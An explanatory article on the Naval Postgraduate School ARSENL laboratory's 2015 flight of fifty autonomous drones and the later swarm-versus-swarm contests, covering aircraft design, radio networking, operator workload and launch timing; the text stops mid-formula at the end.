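# The Naval Postgraduate School's ARSENL laboratory and its 2015 flight of fifty drones

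## What was ARSENL, and why did it want to fly fifty aircraft at once?

On 27 August 2015, a team from the US Naval Postgraduate School flew fifty small unmanned aircraft at once over Camp Roberts, a National Guard base in California. The aircraft flew in two groups of 25, with two people in charge of all fifty, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015).

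The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) is a graduate university in Monterey, California, run by the US Navy mostly for serving officers. The team belonged to the Advanced Robotic Systems Engineering Laboratory, or ARSENL, in the school's systems engineering department. The laboratory's purpose is military, and the school's *Laboratories and Research* page, which still lists ARSENL, describes an effort to design, develop and deploy a drone swarm "in combat missions".

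Timothy Chung, an assistant professor of systems engineering, led the project and played a leading part in setting up the laboratory. By 2017 he had moved to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kevin Jones was the lead aeronautical engineer. Michael Clement, who had worked on networks at the school for ten years, managed the radio links between the aircraft. Marianna Jones prepared the aircraft, ran the software checks before flight and launched them. Duane Davis, a research assistant professor, spoke for the laboratory in 2016 as it turned to mock battles. Michael Day, a research associate, later left for the Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose swarm flew against ARSENL's in 2017. These details come from two Naval Postgraduate School accounts, a story on a twenty-aircraft flight in May 2015 and a later one (Naval Postgraduate School, 2017). The rest of the team were students, summer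 interns and naval reservists.

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no one aboard. Fifty drones that each have a pilot on the ground are separate flights rather than a swarm, and every added aircraft needs another person. In the words of the U.S. Navy announcement, this older way of working makes for "a very large footprint with many moving parts". A swarm is a group of robots that share information and coordinate, and that people command as a group. Each aircraft broadcasts its position by radio and adjusts its flight to the positions it receives from the others. The person on the ground gives an instruction to the whole group, or to a part of it (a sub-swarm), and the aircraft steer themselves.

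In 2015 the drones' coordination was simple. *Follow The Leader*, a New Hampshire Public Radio report from the May trials, describes drones that worked out which of them was the leader and then followed 50 metres behind it. Engineers call this leader-follower behaviour, in which each aircraft keeps a set position relative to a leader. Some definitions of a swarm are stricter. *UAV Swarm Tactics* (Gaertner, 2013), a master's thesis that Chung supervised, starts from a definition in which individuals rely on local sensing and the behaviour of the whole emerges from their reactions to one another. ARSENL's aircraft fit that definition only loosely, since a follower located its leader from radio messages rather than with its own sensor.

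### The saturation problem

A ship or base has a limited number of guns and missiles, and each can deal with only so many targets in a given time. In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more aircraft than the defender can stop at once, so some get through. Cheap drones let far more attackers do this. Chung compared it to playing tennis against an entire fifth-grade class, with every child lobbing balls over the net.

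The second concern was cost. Raymond Buettner, who directed the school's consortium for robotics research (CRUSER), wrote in the project's statement of purpose that it was unsustainable to keep using expensive defences against cheap threats (Buettner, 2017, *A Swarm vs. Swarm Autonomous Systems Grand Challenge Competition*).

A group of NPS master's students outside ARSENL had already tried to quantify this. In *UAV Swarm Attack*, Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues (2012) built a spreadsheet model of eight small drones on suicide missions attacking a Navy destroyer, and ran it 500 times. On average, 3.82 of the eight hit the ship. The most cost-effective remedy was to add more mounts of the ship's rapid-fire close-in gun, which reduced the average to 2.50 hits and would cost $816 million for 62 destroyers over a twelve-year life. With jamming equipment as well, the average fell to 1.56 hits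 for $1.84 billion, and with decoy launchers too, it fell to 1.12 hits for $2.86 billion.

Even the most expensive of these packages let through about one drone in seven. The results depend on the students' assumptions about radar ranges and gun accuracy, and the study included no flights. Each further step cost about a billion dollars, and the later ones improved the defense less, as one would expect.

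Some of the drones in that model were Harpys, an Israeli type that finds and destroys enemy radars. Chung named the same weapon when a local reporter asked what sort of attack he had in mind. *Naval Postgraduate School aims to break drone record* (Molnar, 2015) reports that the research partly supported a classified project on how an adversary might use large groups of drones.

The idea of countering cheap, numerous attackers with a swarm of cheap defenders came from elsewhere in the school, not from the students. The thesis *Multi-Agent Task Negotiation Among UAVs to Defend Against Swarm Attacks* (2012), which later work credits to M. A. Day, simulated groups of friendly drones that divided the attackers among themselves to stop as many as possible. Gaertner, a captain in the German Army, developed the idea further the next year and called a defensive swarm "one possible countermeasure".

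Gaertner's simulation put fifty drones on each side of an arena ten kilometres square. Each side had a home base to protect, and won by destroying the other's base or all of its drones. The most important finding concerned how much weight a swarm gave to attack over defence. In a companion mathematical model the more offensive swarm did better, and in the simulation even a smaller swarm could destroy the enemy base if it concentrated its force and accepted heavy losses. These findings are a little awkward for the defensive case for the research, but Chung told the Naval Postgraduate School that the team wanted to find both offensive and defensive uses.

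### Fifty against fifty

This led to a plan for a tournament. The Navy's request for proposals, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Navy buys 100 drones for ‘swarm vs. swarm’ training exercise*, set out a contest of "50 vs. 50" drones in 2015. Over two weeks, eight teams would fly real aircraft outdoors ("live-fly") in single-elimination matches. In each match, two swarms would fight for control of the air while defending something valuable on the ground, attacking the opponent's, or both. Buettner's statement names the Office of Naval Research as sponsor.

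Chung wanted universities across the country to take part, share information and rewrite their code between rounds. There would be no weapons. In an early interview with the trade publication Airforce Technology, he described a game of tag in which satellite positioning would show when one aircraft came close enough to another to score a hit. The teams would start at five against five and work upward, and virtual battles on the ground would save time and money.

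Davis said in 2016, in the Naval Postgraduate School report on a later ten-against-ten trial, that the team wanted a big goal from the start and that fifty is a very large swarm by the standards of aviation. The public accounts don't trace the number to a threat assessment. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes most earlier outdoor work with several fixed-wing drones as involving two to five at a time.

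ARSENL had to fly one swarm before it could fly two against each other. In a match of fifty a side, each team must be able to launch fifty aircraft, keep them apart and land them. Davis described a single flight of fifty as the team's main focus until August 2015. Gaertner's simulations could not show whether such a flight was possible, because they began with both swarms already airborne, assumed perfect radio contact and ignored fuel.

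Launching was the hardest of these problems to solve. A fixed-wing aircraft stays up only while it moves forward, so it can't hover until the others are ready; it has to circle, which drains the battery. With about 50 minutes of flight per battery and one launch a minute, the fiftieth aircraft would take off just as the first ran out of power. Airforce Technology reported that the team had this problem on a smaller scale early on, when they threw the aircraft by hand. The first ones up were near the end of their batteries by the time the last ones flew, so the students built launchers out of plastic plumbing pipe to launch them faster.

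### The aircraft and its two computers

ARSENL began with drones of military heritage and then turned to hobby shops, because it needed so many. From 2012 it used the Zephyr, a flying wing in light foam with a propeller at the back. The version in the 2015 flights, the Zephyr II, had these characteristics, as Chung and colleagues give them:

| Feature | Zephyr II |
|---|---|
| Wingspan | 1.45 m |
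| Take-off weight | 2.5 kg |
| Cruising speed | 18 m/s (about 65 km/h) |
| Endurance | about 50 minutes |
| Target cost per aircraft | US$1,000 or less, without labour |

Nearly everything aboard was off-the-shelf hobby equipment, including the GoPro camera in the nose. The team kept the airframe as small and light as it could, to save money and to limit the harm if one came down in the wrong place. It added a few 3D-printed plastic parts and a circuit board that replaced much of the wiring. The printed nose used about $8 of material and saved an hour or more of work on each aircraft, which added up to weeks across a fleet of more than eighty. The $1,000 was a goal that left out that labour, so it is not what a finished drone cost the Navy, though New Hampshire Public Radio reported about $1,000 as the price of each.

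Low cost mattered for the military idea as well as for the budget, because a drone too expensive to lose is of little use against a saturation attack. Chung told Airforce Technology that letting the aircraft make more decisions reduces the number of people on the ground but makes each machine more complex, and perhaps so expensive that nobody wants to risk crashing it.

To get around this, ARSENL put two modest computers in each aircraft and split the work between them. The first, the autopilot, was an off-the-shelf unit that kept the aircraft stable and steered it to a given latitude, longitude and altitude. A drone flying alone could use the same unit. The second, the autonomy computer, was a small board with roughly the processing power of a smartphone of the time. It exchanged messages with the other aircraft and with the ground, and sent the autopilot the points to fly to.

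When one aircraft follows another, the follower's autonomy computer receives the leader's position by radio, estimates where the leader will be, works out where the follower should be relative to it, and sends that point to the autopilot. The autopilot turns, climbs or descends towards the point. The leader moves on before the follower arrives, so the autonomy computer sends a new point. Chung and colleagues compare the autopilot to a rabbit that finds its own way to a carrot, while the autonomy computer "moves the carrot".

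The arrangement let the team write and rewrite swarm behaviours without touching the part that kept the aircraft flying. If the software on the autonomy computer detected an unexpected or unsafe state, such as two conflicting behaviours running together, it switched the behaviours off and sent the aircraft to circle at a safe spot. Directing an aircraft from point to point was sufficient for holding formation behind a leader, but it made the aircraft fly smoothly enough but not aggressively. The team already wanted to command speed, turn rate and climb rate directly.

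### From six aircraft to fifty

The flights took place at Camp Roberts, in the south of Monterey County, where the Naval Postgraduate School can use an airfield under restricted airspace. This was a considerable advantage. Chung told the school that regulations held him back more than technology did, because permission to fly many autonomous aircraft together was so hard to get.

The team flew more aircraft on each outing, going from six in December 2014 to nine in February 2015, 12 in April and 20 on 15 May. Stewart's *ARSENL Breaks Previous Records, Flies 20 Autonomous UAVs*, written for the school, records the May flight. The team had aimed to fly 24 aircraft that day. The 20 it launched flew in two sub-swarms of ten, and each sub-swarm selected its own leader. The ground crew still launched the aircraft one at a time from rails, using a bungee cord, and the first aircraft's battery life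 limited how long they could take.

The team then flew thirty aircraft on 16 July, according to the caption of a Navy photograph by Ehrlich (2015) in *UAVs at Camp Roberts*. The flight of fifty came six weeks later, though the Navy's announcement gives the interval as five weeks. The team had gone from flying six aircraft to fifty in under nine months. According to Marianna Jones, it had spent about two years on the project before the May flight.

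The school and the Navy presented several of these flights as records. The school's story on the May flight referred to "what are believed to be world records", and Chung said he believed the flight was a first for autonomous fixed-wing teams of that size. In July, a Navy caption called the earlier mark a world record without that qualification. None of these accounts mentions an outside body that checked. Davis said in 2016 that before ARSENL nobody had really been doing distributed control of large aerial swarms. That is fair if the emphasis is on "large", but the laboratory's own paper cites a Swiss-led project that had flown fixed-wing robots as a flock outdoors in 2011.

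## How did two operators control fifty aircraft, and what did the flight show?

The team prepared 68 aircraft for the flight on 27 August. It had learned from experience to ready four for every three it wanted to fly, and at that rate 68 would yield 51. A technician inspected each airframe, checked the control surfaces and radio links, verified the software settings, calibrated sensors such as the barometer, and fitted the batteries and camera. Chung and colleagues calculated that at 20 minutes per aircraft, already much quicker than usual for working drones, a single station would need more than 22 hours. The team wrote software to simplify the checks, which cut them to less than ten minutes per aircraft, and ran three stations in parallel. Preparing all 68 then took just under four hours.

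### One aircraft's flight

Once cleared, an aircraft went to an electric launcher that the laboratory had built. A reader on the launcher identified each aircraft by its radio tag, since the dozens of foam wings looked identical. A crew member triggered each launch with a wireless game controller, and sensors at both ends of the launcher blocked the launch if anyone stood too close.

The aircraft then climbed by itself to an altitude the team had assigned in advance. The flight plan put the first 25 aircraft in one stack and the next 25 in another beside it, with a gap between the two. Altitudes within a stack were 15 metres apart, so the highest aircraft flew 360 metres above the lowest. The spacing had to be wide enough to allow for errors in satellite altitude readings, but the team also wanted to keep the swarm fairly compact.

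On arrival, each aircraft circled in a racetrack pattern until it was assigned a sub-swarm and a behaviour to carry out. Afterwards it flew to a holding area and joined a queue to land. All the aircraft aimed for the same landing spot, using one of two approaches that the team selected just beforehand according to the wind. Each descended automatically, then a recovery crew collected it and switched it off, and technicians inspected it for damage. Each autopilot also had a geofence, a software boundary meant to keep the aircraft inside the flying area.

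### How the aircraft shared information

A conventional drone has its own high-capacity radio link to the ground. Separate links become impractical with fifty aircraft, so ARSENL put them all on one Wi-Fi network. Each aircraft also carried two spare radios for fault-finding and emergencies, one for flying it by hand and one connected directly to the autopilot.

Each aircraft broadcast its position and altitude ten times a second, and its identity, sub-swarm and system health twice a second. Together, fifty aircraft sent 600 messages a second. They used UDP, a simple internet protocol that does not check whether a message has arrived. This is sensible for positions, because the next message follows a tenth of a second later, and an aircraft at cruising speed covers only 1.8 metres in that time.

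The autonomy computer on each aircraft combined the incoming positions into a picture of the whole swarm and updated it ten times a second. Between messages, it estimated each neighbour's current position from its last known position and movement, a method called dead reckoning. The pictures could therefore differ slightly from one aircraft to another. Robohub's *Fifty planes in the air running ROS & Gazebo* (2015) describes the software as largely open-source. The autopilot ran a modified version of ArduPilot, and the autonomy computer ran the Robot Operating System, a common toolkit for passing messages between a robot's programs.

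Commands used the same network. The operator often sent many or all of the aircraft a single message stating what the group should do, and each aircraft worked out its own part. For leader-follower flight, each computer chose as leader the highest aircraft in the sub-swarm, according to its own picture. The aircraft did not need to vote, because computers with the same picture and the same rule choose the same leader. Every aircraft except the leader followed exactly one other, and the scheme prevented loops, in which A follows B while B follows A.

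Chung and colleagues write that this rule "ideally" produces a single leader. It could fail if some aircraft had lost contact with the highest one and picked the next highest instead. The team had assigned the altitudes, so as long as the aircraft kept to them, it had in effect already chosen the leader.

### Two operators and a field full of people

In ARSENL's earlier trials, one person using ordinary control software could manage no more than five or six drones at once. Giles (2018), in *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability*, a doctoral dissertation at the school, reports the same limit from other research. People can handle more vehicles when each one needs less attention. Air traffic controllers manage 16 or 17 aircraft, and operators of Tomahawk cruise missiles manage up to 12. At five drones each, a swarm of fifty would need ten operators.

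The team divided the work between the two operators by function. The swarm operator commanded the behaviour of all fifty aircraft, and the swarm monitor watched their health. According to Giles, the monitor also separated misbehaving aircraft from the rest. Some of the press got this division wrong, including Elektor's *If you think one drone with rockets is scary…* (2015), which reported one operator for each group of 25. Under that arrangement, doubling the fleet would double the number of operators needed.

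Giles draws on research into how people control robots, which distinguishes systems where the operator's workload stays constant as the swarm grows from those where it increases. The swarm operator's workload was nearly constant, since a single message can tell ten aircraft or 25 to follow a leader. The monitor's workload is less clearly constant, because more aircraft will have more faults. Only one aircraft went wrong in the air on 27 August, so the flight could not show how the monitor would cope with several at once.

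The figure of two operators also excludes most of the people on the airfield. Chung and colleagues list pre-flight technicians, a launch operator and launch crew, a recovery crew and post-flight technicians. Giles adds a mission commander, who oversaw safety. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that a pilot also stood by at the May trials to take over an aircraft if necessary. Neither Chung nor Giles gives a headcount. Flying fifty drones with two operators took far fewer people than assigning a pilot to each, but the work of preparing and recovering the aircraft still grew with the size of the fleet.

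### Fifty minutes of battery

Two students developed the launcher. One of them, Navy lieutenant Raymond Davis (not the Duane Davis who spoke for the laboratory), described its mechanical half in *Mechanical Design and Optimization of Swarm-Capable UAV Launch Systems* (2015). The crew needed 60 to 90 seconds per aircraft with the old bungee, which was too slow for a swarm of fifty.

The crew had once been far slower, taking five to ten minutes per aircraft, and had blamed the bungee for the delay. An earlier group of students watched them work and found that most of the delay came from how they brought aircraft forward and prepared them for launch.

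In the new launcher, an electric motor drives a loop of roller chain, which pulls the aircraft along the rails and releases it at 38 miles an hour (61 km/h). The launcher cost $6,346.59, against a budget of $10,000. On the first day of final testing at Camp Roberts, the motor mount came off an aircraft during the second launch attempt because the contractor that built it had used too little glue. The laboratory had already ordered 100 aircraft under the same contract. The students redesigned the launcher's grip so that it no longer touched the mount, and made 13 successful launches the next day.

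The team aimed for fifty launches in 15 minutes, or one every 18 seconds. The launcher took four seconds to reset and the crew took six to load it. Raymond Davis predicted that a launch every 12 seconds was possible, but the flight of fifty averaged one every 33.5 seconds. Chung and colleagues write that the launcher could fire about once every three seconds, so other steps must have taken up most of the interval. In June, the thesis had already identified the staging of the aircraft as the new bottleneck.

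To calculate the average, let t₁ be the time from the start of launching to the first launch, t₂ the time to the second, and so on up to tₙ for the last of n aircraft. The formula in Chung and colleagues' paper is then:

mean time between launches = (1/n) × [t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + … + (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)]

All the terms in the brackets cancel except tₙ, so the mean is tₙ/n, the total launch time divided by the number of aircraft. At a mean of 33.5 seconds each, fifty aircraft take 1,675 seconds, or about 28 minutes. The mean depends only on the total, so it doesn't show how evenly the launches were spaced, and there were a few unexpected delays in the sequence.

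After the last launch, all fifty aircraft were in the air together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds before they began to land. In *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019), Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated from ARSENL's flight record that the landings took more than 25 minutes, at about 30 seconds each.

Launching, flying together and landing thus took over an hour in total. The batteries lasted only 50 minutes, but no aircraft had to stay up the whole time. If the aircraft landed in the order they took off, the first would have flown for about 38 minutes and the last for about 35. In the reverse order, the first would have needed to fly for more than an hour. Cutting each launch by one second would have given the whole swarm another 50 seconds in the air together. At the students' target of 18 seconds per launch, the swarm would have gained about 13 minutes, more than doubling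 its time together.

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, launched much faster. They had 21 fixed-wing aircraft in the air within 111 seconds, a little over five seconds each. Their aircraft took off after rolling about 20 metres, so they needed a suitable surface but no launcher. Landing was slow for them as well, at about 22 seconds per aircraft.

### What the team measured

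The flight of fifty took 51 sorties because the fifth aircraft to launch began to behave abnormally at about 12:49. The team removed it from the stack manually, landed it safely and launched a replacement. Chung and colleagues credit the pre-flight checks with limiting such faults to one. One fault in 51 sorties is a good rate for aircraft made of hobby parts, but it comes from a single flight of less than an hour and a half, with aircraft the team had picked from a larger pool.

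To judge how well the followers kept formation, the team used the mean position error. At a given moment, each aircraft has a place where it should be relative to its leader and a place where it actually is. The mean position error is the straight-line distance between the two, averaged over all the aircraft in the formation:

MPE(t) = (1/n) × [‖g₁(t) − p₁(t)‖ + … + ‖gₙ(t) − pₙ(t)‖]

Here g is the position an aircraft should have, p is its actual position, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. Averaging the result over time gives one number for the whole manoeuvre. The spread among the aircraft matters too, because an average of 10 metres across twenty aircraft could mean that each was 10 metres out of place, or that nineteen were in position and one was 200 metres away.

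The team applied the measure to a stretch of the flight in which twenty aircraft followed a leader, and the flight produced no equivalent figure for all fifty. Chung and colleagues plotted the error over time, with a band showing its spread, but did not state an average. Liu and colleagues used the same measure on formations of 3 to 21 aircraft and found an average error of around 10 metres, which did not grow noticeably as they added aircraft.

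The radio measurements are more informative, because few people had recorded how a network of this size behaves in the air. Each aircraft sent ten position messages per second and logged how many it received from each of the others. Before the first launch, most received between six and ten. After 15 launches, messages still passed reasonably well among the airborne aircraft and among those waiting on the ground, but poorly between the two groups. By the time 25 were airborne, almost no messages got through between the groups, even though each aircraft raised its transmitting power tenfold after launch.

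Once all fifty aircraft were flying, reception between the two stacks was weaker than within each stack, but not zero. The team thought distance was the likely cause, and wanted to investigate other factors, such as the angle of the antennas as the aircraft banked.

The weak connection between the stacks did little harm to leader-follower flight, since a follower only needs to receive data from its leader. It would matter much more for tasks on which all fifty aircraft had to agree. Duane Davis, Chung and colleagues later developed methods for such tasks in *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination* (2016). Nobody was trying to interfere with the signals during the flight. Giles notes that most research networks of this kind, including ARSENL's, had no encryption, and considers them unsuitable for military missions against an adversary.

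### How autonomous was the flight?

Except for the one that failed, the aircraft took off, climbed, circled, followed their leaders and landed without anyone steering them. People decided nearly everything else, including the altitudes and routes, when each behaviour began and ended, and when to order the landing. In the U.S. Navy announcement, Chung said the robots could make "limited decisions".

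The aircraft stayed apart because each had its own altitude slot and the two stacks had separate airspace, not because they sensed and steered around each other. A follower that misjudged its position would pass above or below its neighbours, so the swarm's safety did not depend on how well it coordinated or on its radio links. This was prudent for a first flight of fifty, but it meant that the flight did not test whether aircraft in a swarm can keep themselves apart. Chung and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work, along with group search, pursuit and dividing up targets. The 27 August flight involved no targets.

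Giles separates automation, in which a system follows fixed rules in a controlled setting, from autonomy, in which it can respond to situations nobody anticipated. By that distinction the flight was mostly automation. When something unexpected happened with the fifth aircraft, people dealt with it. Liu and colleagues go further and write that ARSENL's system did not include collective behaviours or mission coordination. They are right about mission coordination but too harsh about collective behaviours, since following a leader that the group has identified for itself is a simple collective behaviour.

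Flying close together without altitude slots is much harder, as a recent experiment shows. Madabushi, Kopel and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Fixed-Wing Swarming using Receding-Horizon NMPC*, flew up to four aerobatic aircraft, each weighing 120 grams with a 61-centimetre wingspan, through one another's paths in a room at about 4 metres per second. ARSENL's aircraft broadcast their positions. The control software in this experiment also shared where each aircraft planned to go. It planned a short path ahead for each aircraft, treating the others' planned paths as obstacles, and worked out a new path before the old one ran out.

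In 113 seconds of close flight with three or more aircraft, pairs of aircraft crossed paths 86 times and there were three collisions, or about one for every 29 crossings. Madabushi and colleagues call one of the collisions "fatal". Conditions were far easier than those at Camp Roberts because there was no wind, cameras around the room tracked each aircraft 100 times a second, and the computing took place on the ground.

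Madabushi and colleagues modelled a swarm like one of ARSENL's stacks as 25 aircraft in a cube 375 metres on each side. This gives each aircraft about 2.1 million cubic metres, compared with about 18 cubic metres for each of the four aircraft in the indoor experiment. Fifty aircraft form 1,225 possible pairs, and at the indoor experiment's collision rate, some would soon have been lost if they had all flown freely through the same airspace.

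## What happened when swarms were flown against each other?

The fifty aircraft that flew in August 2015 had no opponent. A mock battle would require the aircraft in each swarm to divide the opponents among themselves, know where those opponents were, and score hits without firing anything.

Aircraft depend on the radio much more when they divide up opponents than when they follow a leader. Two aircraft with different information can both go after the same opponent and leave another free. In the 2015 flight, many messages between separate groups of aircraft never arrived.

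### Sharing data over a poor radio network

Davis and colleagues wrote two algorithms to deal with lost messages and tested them in simulation and in live flight. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain how they work in *Transmitter-Selection aided Adaptive Consensus-Based Data Sharing for UAV Swarms*. Each aircraft starts with a list of the whole swarm but only its own data, such as a sensor reading or the task it has taken on. In every round, it broadcasts a request that names the aircraft whose data it still lacks. It keeps asking until it has heard from all of them, so the senders don't need confirmation that a message arrived.

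The algorithms differ in which aircraft reply. Under the "lazy" algorithm, an aircraft sends only its own data, while under the "eager" algorithm it also passes on requested data it has received from others. If aircraft A can't reach aircraft C, but B is in contact with both, B can then pass A's data to C.

Suppose each transmission has a probability p of getting lost, and K aircraft hold the data that C has requested. If all of them reply, and the losses are independent, the chance that C receives at least one reply is:

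1 − p^K

Under the lazy algorithm, only one aircraft ever replies (K = 1). With 75% of messages lost, its reply gets through one time in four. If five aircraft reply, the chance that at least one reply gets through rises to about 76%, but they send the same data five times.

Zhang and colleagues simulated both algorithms at loss rates from 25% to 90%. At 25%, the eager algorithm was slightly faster but sent far more data. At 75% and 90%, the eager algorithm was faster and sent less total data, presumably because the lazy algorithm needed many more rounds. Both could do badly when link quality kept changing, and Zhang and colleagues proposed that only the aircraft with the best link to the requester should reply. This method did well across the conditions they simulated, but they did not test it in flight.

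### The Arbiter

ARSENL addressed the other two problems with referee software called the Arbiter. It simulated what each swarm's sensors would have detected, judged the virtual shots, kept score, enforced the rules and displayed the state of the game. Each aircraft's own software had to keep it from hitting the ground or other aircraft, because the Arbiter did not. The laboratory ran the Arbiter with simulated aircraft as well as real ones, so a team could rehearse a battle without launching anything.

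Because the shots were simulated, mock battles were cheap and safe to repeat. The aircraft really had to fly into position, but a "kill" was a calculation of whether a shot from there would have hit, based on the weapon the programmers had assumed.

### What an earlier simulation had suggested

In Gaertner's simulated battles, the weight each swarm gave to attack over defence mattered most. The mathematical model in the same thesis helps explain why.

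The model starts with a duel between one blue drone and one red. Gaertner gave each a 49% chance of getting behind the other and a 1% chance of destroying the enemy's base instead. At each step, the drone behind had a 60% chance of shooting its opponent down, and the opponent had a 28% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of reversing the roles. With these numbers, the drone that gets behind first wins the duel 75% of the time and loses it 21% of the time. From an even start, each drone wins 47% of duels, and each base is destroyed in 3%.

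Gaertner then combined the duels into a full battle, which nearly always ended with a destroyed base rather than a swarm wiped out. About 6% of duels ended with one side losing its base, and wiping out fifty drones takes at least fifty duels, so few battles would last that long. A small increase in a swarm's tendency to attack the enemy base therefore greatly changed the result. Better aircraft helped less. In a version with ten drones a side, the inferior swarm still won about a quarter of the battles no matter how large the other's advantage became.

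Gaertner called the rule for ending a battle the biggest weakness of the scenario. The rule rewarded attack because it ended the battle as soon as one base fell, even if the winner had too few drones left to save its own base. The probabilities were also assumptions, since nobody had yet flown such a battle.

### Ten against ten

ARSENL flew ten aircraft against ten at Camp Roberts on 3 November 2016. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS ARSENL Advances Team vs Team Swarm Research*, the game was a form of capture the flag. A swarm captured the opposing flag by landing within a certain distance of it, and defended its own by "tagging" attackers in the air. Duane Davis said the team chose competition to get people to develop new swarm behaviours. The school described the test as successful and did not name a winner.

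The contest with the Georgia Tech Research Institute followed on 9 February 2017. Both teams flew Zephyrs, but each had written its own software for coordination and communication. According to Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills*, each side launched ten aircraft, but two on one side had technical problems at launch and could not compete, which left ten against eight. Defense Daily's *Drones Swarm And Skirmish In Navy Test* reports that the aircraft tried to get behind their opponents, as in a dogfight, while an "arbitrator" ruled on the attacks.

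The teams flew three sorties to compare different algorithms. Buettner, speaking for the Naval Postgraduate School, said the school had won one match, tied one and lost one. Three matches with an even result can't show whose software was better, particularly since one side was two aircraft short. Buettner considered the data more important than the results, and said the hard work of analysing it was just beginning.

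During the fighting, people sent only high-level commands or a message to engage, according to Don Davis, who led the institute's robotics work. A safety pilot stood by to take over any aircraft, and the autopilots had built-in limits such as airspace boundaries. People did more between flights, when the Georgia Tech team could email new code to colleagues in Georgia, who checked it on high-performance computers and sent it back to load onto the aircraft.

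Kevin Jones counted the ability to load outside software among the event's most significant lessons. A third party could now write a behaviour and load it into an ARSENL swarm, as the planned national tournament required. Jones also said that there was no significant technical difference between flying swarms of ten and the original "50 vs. 50". A larger contest that April gave some reason to doubt that second claim.

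### The Service Academies Swarm Challenge

Chung, by then a programme manager at DARPA, ran this tournament for more than forty students from the Army, Navy and Air Force academies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Academies Compete in UAV Swarm Experiment* reports that DARPA gave each academy forty aircraft, the software and some basic tactics, and asked the students to build on these with tactics of their own. The Georgia Tech institute built the aircraft and seven launchers, which the Naval Postgraduate School had designed.

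DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) describes the rules. Two teams met in a cube of airspace 500 metres on each side, starting 78 metres above the ground. Each team could fly up to 25 aircraft in each of two 30-minute rounds, mixing fixed-wing drones with quadrotors, which are small, have four rotors and can hover. A team scored by hitting an opposing aircraft with a virtual shot, landing an aircraft on the opponent's large inflatable flag, and launching many aircraft quickly and keeping them in the air.

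| Date, 2017 | Result | Virtual hits in the air | Landings on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Air Force 58, Army 30 | Air Force 13, Army 6 | Air Force 0, Army 1 |
| 24 April | Navy 70, Army 37 | Navy 16, Army 8 | Navy 5, Army 3 |
| 25 April | Navy 86, Air Force 81 | Navy 19, Air Force 18 | Navy 6, Air Force 4 |

Before the event, no academy had flown more than four aircraft at once. On the first day, each side flew twenty. By the final, sixty aircraft were in the air together, with 25 competing on each side and five more per team circling in reserve. In the Navy's match against the Army, fixed-wing aircraft made 23 of the 24 air-to-air hits and quadrotors made one.

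Scores depended on launching as well as tactics. Army took an early lead in the opening match, but Air Force won, in DARPA's judgment because it got a larger swarm up quickly. In Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, Michael Day estimated that a team could spend no more than about 30 seconds launching each aircraft, close to the 33.5 seconds ARSENL had averaged in 2015. At 30 seconds each, a single launcher needs ten minutes to get twenty fixed-wing aircraft up, a third of a round.

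The final also strained the radio network. DARPA reported that, with so many aircraft sharing it, both teams had more trouble commanding their swarms and changing tactics. A contest of fifty against fifty would have put a hundred aircraft on the network and probably required a better one, so Jones's view that only scale remained looks too optimistic. The difficulty also shows how much the teams still relied on people, because a slow command link would have mattered less if the swarms had fought entirely by themselves.

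### Chasing the nearest opponent or sharing out targets

Some of the academy aircraft used a behaviour called "Greedy Shooter", which Georgia Tech had developed in its SCRIMMAGE simulator. Each aircraft went after the nearest opponent without coordinating with the others, so several could chase the same one. Kevin DeMarco, who led the simulator's development, said Greedy Shooter had a 50% success rate in simulation. Georgia Tech had also developed an alternative in which the aircraft negotiated, without a leader, which aircraft would take which opponent.

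Negotiation should waste less effort, but the published results don't show how much less. DeMarco gave no corresponding success rate for it, and the academies' scores don't separate the two algorithms. The institute also compared these methods with the old "wingman" arrangement, in which two aircraft work as a pair. Pairing had advantages over more complicated algorithms, even when computers were tracking every aircraft. DeMarco warned that a swarm of many machines following simple rules can look more intelligent than it is.

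In recent simulations from other departments of the school, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) modelled a group of drones that searched an area while losing members at random (*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*). Allowing nearby drones to share data changed the mathematical form of the relationship between group size and performance. These results are only partly relevant to combat between swarms, because the simulated drones had no opponents to chase.

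Clark and colleagues also modelled a battle between two swarms, with the defenders flying towards the centre of the attacking group. They found a fairly simple formula that relates the attackers' survival to the number of drones and to the range and firing rate of each side's weapons. They could use it to calculate the smallest defending swarm that would succeed. They caution that such formulas are properties of their models, and that checking them against real aircraft is a separate task.

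### What the contests left out

In the February contest, the aircraft had one another's locations from satellite positioning. Opponents in a war would not broadcast theirs, and Georgia Tech expected cameras, radars and other sensors to supply this information in future. The academies' aircraft also had information about every other vehicle, and DeMarco's group was using simulation to find out how much of it was needed for negotiation.

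This is a large omission because a drone that has to find its opponents can miss one, lose it in a turn, or mistake a member of its own swarm for an enemy. Each aircraft may then have a different list of targets, which makes sharing data over a poor network both more important and more difficult. The Arbiter could simulate limited sensors, but simulating a sensor's errors requires knowing what they are.

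The aircraft fired no weapons. The contests showed that real aircraft could manoeuvre against one another under software control while another program scored the encounters. The contests did not measure how many attackers a defensive swarm would stop, which was the question behind ARSENL's original interest in saturation attacks.

### OFFSET and ARSENL after 2017

At DARPA, Chung also managed OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme that developed swarms of aircraft and ground vehicles for fighting in cities. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, call ARSENL's flight of fifty "a direct predecessor". Their team at the defence company Northrop Grumman built one of the programme's two swarm systems. In OFFSET's last field experiment, in November 2021, one person controlled 174 vehicles (84 aircraft and 90 ground robots).

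Taranta and colleagues cite a formula for the number of similar robots that one person can manage:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

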